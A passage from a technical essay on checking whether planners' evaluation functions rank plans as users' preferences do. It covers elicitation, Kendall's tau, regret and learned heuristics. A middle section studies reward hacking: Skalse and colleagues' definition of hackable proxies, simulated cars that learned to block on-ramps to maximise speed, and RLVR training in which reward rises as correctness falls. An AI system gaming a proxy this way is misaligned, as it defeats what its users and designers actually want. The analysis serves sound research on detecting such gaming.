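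LPP also lets Claire choose how to combine her preferences. Lower scores are better. Spaghetti at a restaurant scores 0 for food and 0.7 for convenience, while take-out pizza scores 0.4 for food and 0 for convenience. If the planner adds the scores, the pizza wins with 0.4 against 0.7. If it considers food first and uses convenience only to break ties, the restaurant wins. Claire's statements about food and convenience are the same in both cases, so the assessor also has to ask her how to combine them.

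CP-nets, which Boutilier and others developed in the 1990s, represent preferences without numbers. A user states which value of a feature is better, and the answer may depend on other features, as with the umbrella and the weather. But McGeachie notes that each statement can express a preference about only one feature. A CP-net therefore cannot directly express that medicine on high fuel is better than no medicine on low fuel, which is the kind of statement the delivery example needs.

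| Format | What it can express | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit, one reward per goal | the value of each goal in units of cost | each goal adds the same value in every plan |
| Net benefit with rewards for sets | goals that complement or replace each other | the designer has listed every set that matters |
| PDDL3 | soft goals, deadlines and conditions on the plan's course | the penalties add up, in the usual form |
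| LPP | ranked alternatives and conditions on the plan's course | the chosen combining rule matches the user's trade-offs |
| CP-nets | the better value of one feature, given others | the user doesn't need to state trade-offs between features directly |
| Modular utilities | separate scores for attributes or groups, including under uncertainty | each scored group is utility independent of the rest |

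For the delivery robot, net benefit with one reward per goal is enough. A designer should choose a richer format only when the user's answers require one.

### Questions that settle the delivery example

Asking the user to rate the medicine from 0 to 100 would produce a number with no clear unit. It is better to ask for the most fuel the user would spend to deliver the medicine if there were nothing else to deliver, and then to ask the same about the mail. This user would answer 30 and 5. The value of a plan in units of fuel is then

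30 for medicine + 5 for mail − fuel.

The four plans score 26, 4, 23 and 0, which are half their utilities in the original table. Halving every utility changes no decision.

Even if the user can't give exact figures, the designer can rank the four plans by asking whether the mail is worth the 8 extra units that plan C uses compared with A, and whether the medicine is worth the 11 extra units that C uses compared with B. If the answers are no and yes, A beats C and C beats B. If the user also says the mail is worth 1 unit, B beats D and the ranking is complete.

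These questions assume that the values can be added together and that every unit of fuel matters equally. The designer should check both assumptions, for instance by asking if the mail would be worth less if the robot were already delivering the medicine, or if fuel matters more when the tank is nearly empty. If plans can fail, the designer also needs to ask about risk. The original utilities make plan C with guaranteed success exactly as good as plan A with a one-in-ten chance of failure, so a user who strongly prefers the guaranteed delivery needs a different utility function.

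The number of questions grows quickly if the designer asks about every pair of plans. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends a shortcut by Jansen and colleagues, in which the program works out what else follows from each answer. If the user prefers A to C and C to B, the designer doesn't need to ask about A and B. Twenty plans form 190 pairs, but 69 well-chosen questions are always enough to rank the plans, provided the user can rank every pair.

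This shortcut also prevents the user from giving answers that form a cycle. *A Statistical Case* counts that as an advantage, but it makes mistakes harder for an assessor to detect. If the user misunderstands one question, the program draws conclusions from the mistaken answer and never asks the questions that would expose it. Asking the user a few of the questions whose answers the program has already inferred would be worth the extra time.

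Asking users about their preferences can also change those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction as well as revealing them. A user who has never thought about how much fuel a mail delivery is worth may settle on whatever figure the question suggests. The designer can ask how much fuel the user would be willing to use to deliver the mail, then ask on another day how much fuel the robot would have to save to justify leaving the mail behind. If the answers differ, recording a range is more honest than averaging them.

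### When people can't rank two outcomes

Sometimes a user has no preference between two plans even after thinking carefully. The plans may be equally good, or the user may be unable to rank them at all. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the small improvement test to tell these cases apart. Suppose the user can't choose between plans A and C, and the designer then offers a version of A that uses 3 units of fuel instead of 4. If A and C were equally good, the improved A would have to be better than C. If the user still can't choose, A and C are unrankable for that user.

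A single utility function can't represent this, because it must either rank one plan above the other or score them as equal. Wang suggests using several functions with slightly different weights and recording a preference only when they all agree. Suppose the user values the medicine at between 20 and 40 units of fuel and the mail at between 3 and 10. Whether the mail is worth the 8 extra units in plan C depends on its true value, so A and C stay unranked. Every other pair has a clear winner throughout both ranges. A beats B by at least 20 − 10 − 3 = 7 units, so the assessor can rule out B without forcing the user to choose between A and C.

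This is more informative than listing the plans that no other plan beats on every attribute, a set known as the Pareto front. All four delivery plans are on it. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on a Pareto front, although nobody would struggle to choose between them.

A planner that handles an unranked pair carelessly can still leave the user with a worse plan than they started with. It might swap A for C, since neither is better, and then swap C for a version of A that uses one more unit of fuel. Each swap looks harmless on its own. Some philosophers take examples like this to show that rational preferences must be complete. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, citing work by Thornley and Petersen. A planner can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already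 turned down.

A planner still has to act when two plans are unranked. It could ask the user each time, but Wang warns that this would defeat the purpose of automation when decisions are frequent or urgent, as in driving. For a delivery robot, asking seems sensible if someone is available, and otherwise either plan is acceptable. The assessor shouldn't count either choice as an error.

A user who *won't* answer may lack information, such as how urgently a patient needs the medicine, in which case the designer should find out. Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish "I can't compare these" from "I'm not sure", so an assessor should ask why before recording a pair as unrankable.

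### Are preferences the right standard?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that AI research relies too heavily on preferences, both to describe what people value and to decide what AI systems should do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes this approach as dominant. The approach includes the common practice of training language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

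Their first argument is that preferences come from values and reasons, which a ranking leaves out. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument. In the delivery example, a user who would spend 30 units of fuel on the medicine may have a patient in mind who needs it by noon. If the patient goes home, the medicine may not be worth any fuel, but the planner can't work that out from the utility function.

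They also argue that preferences change and depend on context, and that expected utility theory offers no way to judge whether a preference is acceptable. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a 2026 workshop paper, also rejects aggregated preferences as the target, but proposes a fixed minimum of commitments such as accuracy and honesty.

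Wang replies that standards for a role can also conflict, and can leave options unrankable just as preferences can. A hospital robot's role might require it to deliver quickly and save fuel, without specifying how much extra fuel a faster delivery justifies. Wang also expects preference data to remain important, because it is plentiful and the alternatives tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic.

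For most planners, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single numerical reward in narrow settings, such as travel planning, where people are willing to trade off their values against each other. They also describe classical planners as tools with a limited scope, a description that fits a delivery robot weighing fuel against mail well.

Their objection has more force when a planner's choices affect people other than the user. A nurse might prefer the robot to leave a controlled drug unattended outside a locked ward to save a second trip. The hospital's rules would forbid this, and they should apply however much fuel the plan saves. The designer should write such a rule as a condition that every plan must meet and use the nurse's preferences only to rank the plans that meet it. Recording the user's reason beside each answer also helps, because a later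 designer can then see that "30 units for the medicine" applied to a patient who needed it by noon.

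## Checking whether the function ranks plans as the preferences do

The user's answers give the assessor a ranking of outcomes, perhaps with some pairs left unranked. The assessor can then check whether the evaluation function puts the outcomes in the same order. The check uses only the order of the scores, so it works even though the function and the user's utility are on different scales.

### Counting the pairs

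The test has four steps:

1. Choose the outcomes to compare.
2. List every pair that the user's statements rank, including pairs that follow from several statements together.
3. Score both outcomes in each of these pairs, and record whether the function agrees with the user, ties the two or reverses them.
4. Count the pairs that the statements leave unranked.

The four delivery plans are too few for this check. The preferences "each goal is good" and "less fuel is better" rank none of the six pairs of plans, so any function would pass. A better test set combines the four possible deliveries (both items, medicine only, mail only, nothing) with the four fuel figures in the plans (0, 1, 4 and 12 units), giving 16 outcomes and 120 pairs. The robot can't bring about all of these outcomes, but the user can still rank them.

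| What the user has stated | Ranked pairs | E agrees | E ties | E reverses | Unranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each goal is good, and less fuel is better | 74 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| The same, plus medicine rather than mail, other things equal | 84 | 80 | 4 | 0 | 36 |
| Medicine is worth 30 units of fuel and mail is worth 5 | 120 | 104 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

E passes the test with only the first two statements. The preference for medicine over mail ranks ten more pairs, four at equal fuel and six in which the medicine trip also uses less fuel. E gives 10 points for either delivery, so it ties the four pairs at equal fuel and fails the test. A tie is a fault here because if both trips used 4 units of fuel, for example, both would score 6, and the planner might deliver the mail instead of the medicine.

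The exact fuel values in the last row show 12 reversals. Three are among the plans the robot can carry out, which the user ranks A, C, B and E ranks B, C, A.

E still agrees with the user on 104 of the 120 pairs, or 87 percent. An agreement rate is therefore a poor pass mark. It depends heavily on how many easy pairs the assessor included, such as the 24 that compare the same delivery at different fuel levels. A single reversal shows that E doesn't express the user's preferences, though not how serious the error is.

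A pass is weaker evidence when more pairs are unranked. E's perfect result in the first row left 46 pairs unchecked, including all six pairs of actual plans. Unranked pairs also shouldn't count against the function. If the user can say only that the medicine is worth between 20 and 40 units of fuel and the mail between 3 and 10, plans A and C stay unranked, and E reverses two of the other five pairs.

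Listing every pair soon becomes impractical, since even twenty yes-or-no features give more than 500 billion pairs. For a coding agent, whose outcomes are long histories of prompts, data and test logs, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that describing a single outcome might take terabytes. An assessor can find reversals by sampling pairs but can't rule them out that way, so it helps to know when theory guarantees agreement.

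### Plans with uncertain results

A function can rank every certain outcome correctly and still misrank plans whose outcomes are uncertain. One function that McGeachie and Doyle's method derives from the user's statements scores plans A, C, B and D at 6, 5, 3 and 1, which matches the user's order. Another plan might have a one-in-five chance of ending like A and otherwise end like D. Its average score would be 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, below plan B's 3, but its expected utility would be 0.2 × 52 = 10.4, above plan B's 8.

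The function puts the outcomes in the right order, but the gaps between their scores are wrong. If the planner will face uncertainty, the assessor has to include plans with uncertain outcomes in the test.

Many planners that handle uncertainty use the probability of reaching the goal as their evaluation function. Haddawy and Hanks showed that this probability is guaranteed to rank plans as expected utility does only if utility takes two values, one for success and one for failure.

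Ranking plans by their chance of delivery can differ from ranking them by the user's preferences just because some failures are worse than others. Suppose a trip uses 12 units of fuel and has a 10 percent chance of delivering the medicine. Its expected utility is 0.1 × 60 − 24 = −18. Staying in the depot has no chance of delivering the medicine, but its utility is zero, so the user would rather the robot stayed there.

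The rule can also fail when both plans are likely to succeed:

| Plan | Chance of delivering the medicine | Fuel | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier to succeed | 0.9 | 12 | 0.9 × 60 − 24 = 30 |
| Less likely to succeed | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 × 60 − 8 = 40 |

Using 8 more units of fuel lowers the user's utility by 16, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of delivery by more than 16/60, or about 0.27. No plan can improve that much on one that already succeeds 80 percent of the time.

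Haddawy and Hanks's result concerns all conceivable pairs of plans. If every available plan used the same amount of fuel and none carried mail, the probability of delivery would rank them correctly, even though the user cares about fuel and mail.

### Guarantees from bounds

Haddawy and Hanks also derived a weaker guarantee, which lets a planner discard an unfinished plan without working out its expected utility. The value of a goal runs from 0 (not met at all) to 1 (fully met). A good partial result, φ, is worth at least u(φ), and a poor one, ψ, is worth at most u(ψ). Plan 1 is known to achieve φ with a probability of at least α, and plan 2 is known to get no further than ψ with a probability of at least β.

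In the worst case, plan 1 achieves φ with probability α and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected utility is α·u(φ). In the best case, plan 2 ends at ψ with probability β and otherwise meets the goal in full, which gives β·u(ψ) + (1 − β). Plan 1 must be better if its worst case beats plan 2's best case, which happens when

α > [β·u(ψ) + 1 − β] / u(φ).

With u(φ) = 0.9, u(ψ) = 0.2 and β = 0.9, the threshold is (0.18 + 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.31. A plan with a one-in-three chance of the good result is then the better choice, however the planner completes the two plans.

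The published formula also covers deadlines by dividing the value of the goal over time. Suppose the two halves of a shift count equally, and the only information available is that plan 2 will probably stay at ψ for the first half. Plan 2's best case must then include complete success in the second half, so it rises to 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) + 0.1 = 0.64, and the threshold rises to 0.71. If plan 1 also achieves φ only in the second half, its worst case is halved and the threshold becomes 1.42, which is impossible to meet because a probability cannot exceed 1.

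An earlier version of this approach, in a 1990 workshop paper by Haddawy and Hanks, limited how much utility could vary among outcomes that meet the goal and among those that don't. Wellman and Doyle objected in 1991 that when a person has several goals or competing objectives, variations in other features "can defeat any fixed bounds".

In the delivery example, if the robot can use at most 12 units of fuel, the worst outcome with the medicine has a utility of 60 − 24 = 36, and the best outcome without it (mail delivered on no fuel) has a utility of 10. With this limit, any plan with more than a 57 percent chance of delivering the medicine beats any plan that certainly won't deliver it. But if the robot can use 30 units, the worst outcome with the medicine has a utility of 0, so even a plan that is certain to deliver it may be worse than one that certainly won't. Certain delivery stops guaranteeing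 a better plan once the fuel limit reaches 25 units.

Haddawy and Hanks's 1998 model partly addresses this. It gives each goal its own utility function and puts fuel, time and other resources in a separate one. It assumes these components are utility independent of one another, so using more fuel can't change the bounds on the medicine goal. A plan that is better on one component and no worse on the others is then better overall.

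The independence assumption doesn't hold for every set of goals. If a truck is useless unless it is both loaded and fuelled, the designer must combine the two conditions into a single goal. Haddawy and Hanks expect designers to check independence by asking the user about a few cases. When one plan is more likely to deliver the medicine but uses more fuel, the planner still needs a measure of how much fuel the medicine is worth, a point central to Wellman and Doyle's criticism.

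When such comparisons are possible, they can save a lot of work. In Haddawy and Hanks's main example, a planner has 41 ways to get tomatoes from a farm to a warehouse. A closed truck protects the tomatoes on either of two roads, but the mountain road takes 60 minutes and 2 gallons of fuel, while the valley road takes 70 minutes and 3 gallons. Anyone who prefers earlier deliveries and less fuel should choose the mountain road, however much they value each. This kind of reasoning cut the 41 plans to 13 before the planner calculated any expected utilities.

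Such pairs are a good place to begin the ordinal test because an assessor needs little information from the user to judge them. If a function favours the valley road for the closed truck, the assessor can reject the function without asking what a ton of tomatoes is worth.

### Proxies that never reverse a pair

Researchers have studied the same question in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Designers there also write a numerical reward, which is usually a proxy for what they want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of a proxy that a program can score higher on while doing worse at what the designers want.

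Their definition compares policies. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random, and its value J is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. A proxy and the true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) < J(π′) under the proxy, and J(π) > J(π′) under the true reward.

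If there is no such pair, they are *unhackable*. This is the ordinal test with ties allowed. In the second row of the delivery table, E has four ties and no reversals, so it would pass. A reward that gives every policy the same value would also pass, since it ranks no policy above another. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial and set it aside.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

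| True value of each room | Proxy value of each room | Reversed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom against kitchen |

A designer can safely leave out the kitchen, but not both the kitchen and the bedroom, because those two together are worth more than the attic. Treating the rooms as equal is also safe as long as no room is worth more than the other two combined.

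These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also decide at random. The proxy in the first row assigns 0.5 to cleaning only the attic with probability one half, and 0 to cleaning only the kitchen. The true values are 0.5 and 1, so this proxy, which was safe under the original assumption, now reverses a pair.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and policies whose choices depend only on the current state. If a set of such policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it), then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent, meaning that they rank all its policies identically. The paper's abstract gives a shorter version, that two rewards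 can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. This omits the exception for equivalent pairs, such as a reward and its double.

A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking an action in a state multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. Small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. If the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, they rank every policy the same way. Otherwise, some small change raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other, so the two rewards rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders.

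Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the best possible value, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because each of these sets contains an open set. Ignoring policies that no competent program would end up with therefore doesn't avoid the theorem.

### Why the set of available plans matters

The theorem does not apply to a finite list of plans, which is what most classical planners choose from. Removing plans from the list may remove reversed pairs but cannot add any. For example, if the mail office is closed, the delivery robot has only plans A and D, and E ranks them as the user does.

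Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite and stopping as soon as two policies that it ranked differently become tied. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so at that point the proxy has lost a distinction but hasn't reversed the order of any pair.

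*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this proof also requires that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line. If they do, as is always the case with only two policies, the first tie makes the reward trivial, and every other proxy either keeps the order or reverses it. The condition is easy to meet with three or more varied policies.

So a planner with a fixed list of plans can safely use a function cruder than the user's utility. But the proof shows only that such functions exist, and a designer still has to run the ordinal test to find out whether a particular function qualifies.

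Limiting the policies in some other way may or may not help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a system that chooses among five outputs and has an average true reward of about 0.31 at the start. It compares two proxies with the same largest error, 0.9, under a method that can shift the system's choices only in a limited direction and by a limited amount. One proxy overrates outputs that are rare at the start. The method can't concentrate on the worst of them, and the true reward rises to about 0.60. The other proxy overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls to about 0.04. Since the largest errors are equal, the difference comes from whether the method can shift the system's choices far enough toward the outputs where the proxy is most wrong.

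Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts reversed pairs that a learning program would almost never meet. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, agree and replace it with a comparison against a base policy, such as how people do the job now. They require the proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy optimal under the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. In a traffic simulator, higher average speed was correlated with shorter commutes under normal driving. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained automated cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely.

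Suppose hospital staff have been choosing among the four delivery plans equally often. The correlation between E and the user's utility is then about 0.45, and the average utility is 26.5. The planner picks plan B, whose utility of 8 is below that average, so E is hackable. But if the staff had left the robot in the depot nine times out of ten and split the remaining trips equally among the other plans, the average utility would be about 3.5, and plan B would count as an improvement. E reverses the same three pairs in both cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It suits a designer who wants to know whether the planner will do better than current practice, but meeting it doesn't show that the planner serves the user well.

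The correlation can also be misleading. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) argues that the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount where the base policy never goes, and that strong optimisation may lead there. If the staff had never sent the robot out with only the mail, the correlation would cover only plans A, C and D and would be about 0.94. E would look excellent, but the planner would still choose plan B.

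Another way to narrow the test is to consider only the policies that training actually passes through. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, do this for language models that earn a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts their answer. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) of all answers are correct. In an idealised model of training, two points with a higher reward but fewer correct answers at the later one exist exactly when, at some moment,

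p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

For example, if p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect this from even a complete training record alone, because the record would be the same if every accepted answer had been correct. An assessor likewise can't run the ordinal test on E's scores without separate information about what the user wants.

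A planner with the user's exact utility function can still rank two plans in the wrong order if its model of what its actions do is wrong. Suppose the problem file lists 8 units of fuel for plan C instead of 12. The planner then calculates C's utility as 70 − 16 = 54 and ranks it above A, at 52, although C's true utility is 46. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the ordinal test to such errors and proves a similar theorem. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two models of how the world works either rank all the policies identically or rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one of the models gives every policy the same value.

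*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also offers a more practical standard, which ignores small disagreements. It counts a reversal only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than a tolerance ε. Let δ be the largest error in the probability that the planner's model gives to any set of next states, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the planner looks ahead no further than

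H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

steps, where distant steps count for less and H measures the effective number. With ε = 1 and an error of 1 percent, H is 11. Cutting the error to a hundredth of that extends H only to 101. For a planner that looks further ahead than its model allows, the assessor should take the outcomes in the ordinal test from records of what the robot actually did, because the planner's own predictions may hide the reversal.

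## Measuring what the errors cost

The ordinal test treats all reversed pairs alike, but some do the user far more harm than others. Choosing plan C over plan A loses 6 points of utility, while choosing D over C loses 46. Few useful functions rank every pair correctly, so an assessor also needs to measure how much harm the errors do.

### Regret and rank correlation

Regret is the utility of the best available plan minus the utility of the chosen plan. Choosing by the score E leads to plan B, so the regret is 52 − 8 = 44. A unit of fuel is worth 2 points to this user, so the mistake is as bad as wasting 22 units of fuel. If plans have uncertain results, the assessor should use expected utilities, because a good choice can turn out badly by chance.

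Kendall's tau (τ) measures the rank correlation between two complete rankings:

τ = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and it averages 0 for random rankings. E orders three of the six pairs of plans as the user does and reverses the other three, so its tau is 0.

Two other functions show how the measures can diverge. One gives 30 points for the medicine instead of 10, and the other keeps the 10 points but leaves out the mail.

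| Function | Ranking | τ | Plan chosen | Regret | Regret if A is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | B, C, A, D | 0 | B | 44 | 38 |
| 30 for medicine + 10 for mail − fuel | C, A, B, D | 0.67 | C | 6 | 0 |
| 10 for medicine − fuel | A, D, B, C | 0 | A | 0 | 46 |

The function that leaves out the mail has the same tau as E but no regret, because it ranks the best plan, A, first and its only errors are in the order of the other three. If A becomes unavailable, those errors leave the robot in the depot, and the user loses more than under E.

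Regret is therefore the right measure for a function that chooses once from a known list of finished plans. Tau is more useful if the function has to compare many sets of options, as it does during a search. But tau gives every reversal the same weight, so an assessor who knows the utilities can do better by averaging the regret over the choices the planner is likely to face. If the planner faced each of the six pairs of plans equally often, the average regret would be 14.7 for E, 1 for the function that gives the medicine 30 points, and 15.3 for the one that leaves out the mail.

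Tau also depends on which outcomes the assessor includes. Over the 16 outcomes in the ordinal test, E ranks 104 of 120 pairs as the user does and reverses 12, for a fairly high tau of 0.77. On the four real plans, however, E does worse than a random choice, which would have an average regret of 25.5.

An assessor can calculate regret even when the user gives only ranges. If the medicine is worth 20 to 40 units of fuel and the mail 3 to 10, the regret from choosing B is equivalent to 9 to 34 units. The regret is at most 2 units for A and at most 5 for C. B is a serious mistake anywhere in those ranges, while the choice between A and C hardly matters.

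An admissible heuristic can't raise the cost of the plan A\* returns, so neither measure is needed to judge that plan. The assessor needs to know how much time the heuristic saves. In greedy search, the heuristic affects both the plan and the search time, so the assessor should measure the regret of the returned plans and separately look for what makes the search fast.

### What makes greedy search fast

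A more accurate heuristic can make greedy search much slower. *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* (Wilt and Ruml, 2016) demonstrated this on a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 12 disks and four pegs. The heuristics came from pattern databases, which are tables of exact solution costs for a simplified puzzle. One table covered only the eight largest disks. Adding a second table for the four smallest disks brought the estimates closer to the true cost, and they still never exceeded it.

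| Heuristic | States explored by A\* | States explored by greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| Eight largest disks | 4,618,913 | 771 |
| Eight largest and four smallest disks | 2,153,558 | 36,023 |

The extra table halved the work for A\* but made greedy search explore 47 times as many states. Greedy search favored states with the small disks already on the target peg, although those disks would have to move again to let the large ones through. When the estimate counted only the large disks, the search could always reach the goal without passing through a state with a higher estimate.

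Wilt and Ruml then looked for a number that would predict when greedy search works well. They compared greedy search with weighted A\*, which orders states by g + w × h and behaves more like greedy search as the weight w grows. Greedy search was the fastest in six of their ten main test domains. In the other four, weighted A\* with a moderate weight was faster, and in two of those even ordinary A\* explored fewer states than greedy search.

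The table shows six of the ten domains. TopSpin is a puzzle in which a turntable reverses the order of three or four neighbouring disks at a time, and City Navigation is an artificial road network.

| Domain | Greedy search fastest? | Average error | τ with true cost | τ with number of actions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | yes | 29% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sliding tiles, equal costs | yes | 33% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
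| TopSpin, three disks | yes | 26% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| TopSpin, four disks | no | 33% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Sliding tiles, unequal costs | no | 29% | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| City Navigation 4 4 | no | 37% | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The average error doesn't separate the two groups, since it is 29 percent in both the Towers of Hanoi and the tile puzzle with unequal costs. Multiplying every estimate by 100 would make the error enormous but wouldn't change the order of the states, so the search would be the same. The correlation between the estimates and the true cost doesn't separate them either, because it is higher in City Navigation than in the easier version of TopSpin.

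The last column, which Wilt and Ruml call the goal distance rank correlation, does separate them. Greedy search was fastest in the domains where this correlation was above roughly 0.4. City Navigation shows why counting actions helps. Short hops within a city have very low cost, so a state can have a low remaining cost and still be many actions away from the goal. The straight-line distance predicts the cost fairly well but barely predicts the number of hops.

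The 0.4 threshold is only a rough guide. Wilt and Ruml chose it after seeing the results, and the domains on either side of it score 0.38 and 0.42. In seven of the ten domains, counting actions gives the same correlation as adding up costs, so the evidence for counting actions comes from the other three. Wilt and Ruml also report an exception, a better-connected version of City Navigation in which the heuristic had almost no correlation with the number of actions. Greedy search still did well there because the heuristic's correlation with true cost was about 0.95.

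The comparisons between heuristics for the same puzzle are more convincing. Wilt and Ruml had a program build a pattern database for an 11-tile sliding puzzle by adding tiles one at a time, each chosen to raise the goal distance rank correlation as much as possible. Greedy search explored an average of 427 states with this database, compared with 17,641 for an average database that tracked the same number of tiles. The program's database was the fourth best of all 462 possible ones. The program estimated the correlation by searching backward from the goal and sampling the states it reached, so a designer can use the method without first solving a large set of tasks.

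The earlier paper *Speedy Versus Greedy Search* (Wilt and Ruml, 2015) offers an explanation for the advantage of counting actions. It found that heuristics estimating the number of actions left tend to have smaller local minima, which are regions that a search can leave only by passing through states with higher estimates.

### Training heuristics to rank

If greedy search uses only the order of the estimates, a learning program needn't reproduce the true costs. *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (2016) reported that Kendall's tau is a better indicator of a heuristic's quality for greedy search than the usual measure of numerical error. Researchers have since trained neural networks and simpler models on rankings.

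Greedy search can return a poor route even when its heuristic is exact. Suppose the delivery robot could also reach the ward through a loading bay, using 9 units of fuel to get to the bay and 1 more from there. An exact heuristic gives remaining costs of 1 at the bay, 2 at the lift and 5 at the corridor door, so greedy search goes to the bay and returns a route that uses 10 units, although the lift route uses 4. The regret is 12.

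Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, define a perfect ranking to avoid this. In a perfect ranking, the next state on some optimal plan scores strictly better than every other state on the list at every step. They prove that a search explores only states on that plan if and only if its heuristic ranks states this way. The proof is short because the search always picks the state with the best score. Any estimates that put the lift below the bay and the door would work for the first step, whether they are 1, 2 and 3 or 10, 50 and 900.

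To train a heuristic this way, they take solved tasks and compare each state on the plan with the alternatives that the search could have chosen instead. For greedy search, each comparison adds a penalty of

log(1 + eʳ), where r = h(state on the plan) − h(alternative).

With the original estimates of 2 at the lift and 1 at the door, r is 1 and the penalty is 1.31. Swapping the estimates lowers the penalty to 0.31. The usual method instead penalises the squared difference between the estimate and the true cost, typically only for states on the plan. Its error can be zero even when a bad alternative has a lower estimate than any state on the plan. Correcting this requires the true cost from each alternative, which means solving many more tasks. The ranking method uses only the fact that the plan didn't visit those alternatives.

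Chrestien and colleagues compared ranking with estimating cost on eight domains, using the same network design for both methods in each domain. With a penalty designed for A\*, ranking solved more tasks in all eight domains under A\*, including 91 percent against 36 percent in a domain about lifts. With a penalty designed for greedy search, ranking did better in four domains under greedy search and tied in the other four, so their statement that it was always better is slightly too strong. A heuristic trained for greedy search often did worse in A\*, so the designer has to know which search will use the heuristic before training it.

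*Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings* (Hao, Trevizan and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of comparisons needed by requiring only that each state on the plan rank above its parent and its siblings, the other states reachable from that parent in one step. The remaining comparisons follow from chains of these. A plan of n steps with b options at each step then needs about bn comparisons, instead of a number that grows with n².

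On 900 competition tasks, the best network solved 421 when trained to rank and 345 when trained to estimate cost. The older FF heuristic, which uses no learning, solved 430. The trained network generally explored fewer states than FF and found better plans, but it took longer to evaluate each state.

The gain from ranking varies with the model and the tasks. In *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024), a linear model trained to rank solved 520 of the same 900 tasks, and one trained on cost solved 502. On versions of the tasks with numerical quantities, ranking helped the linear model solve 66 more tasks but helped a neural network solve only 7 more.

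Designers can also protect the search from a bad learned ranking. *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) keeps two lists of unexplored states, one ordered by the learned ranking and one by a standard heuristic, and alternates between them when choosing the next state to explore.

Rankings may be especially useful across domains, where costs have no common scale. In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) trained a network to rank the available actions in each state, so that it could act without search. On domains not used in training, it solved an average of 22.6 percent of the large test tasks, compared with 3.3 percent for random choices. Ranking alone doesn't explain this result, because a version that also ranked actions, but lacked information about which actions make others possible and how close each is to the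 goal, solved only 0.6 percent.

Judging a learned heuristic requires running the planner with it, because a good training score does not guarantee good planning performance. In *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, Chen (2025) carried out more than a million planning runs with different settings for a family of learned heuristics and found no strong, statistically significant correlation between the training measures and planning performance.

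All of this work, like Hansson and Mayer's count of moves that lead closer to the goal, measures agreement with distance or cost rather than with anyone's preferences. Even a perfect ranking reflects only the stated goal and cost measure, so it can lead the delivery planner to choose plan B.

### Counting the computing time

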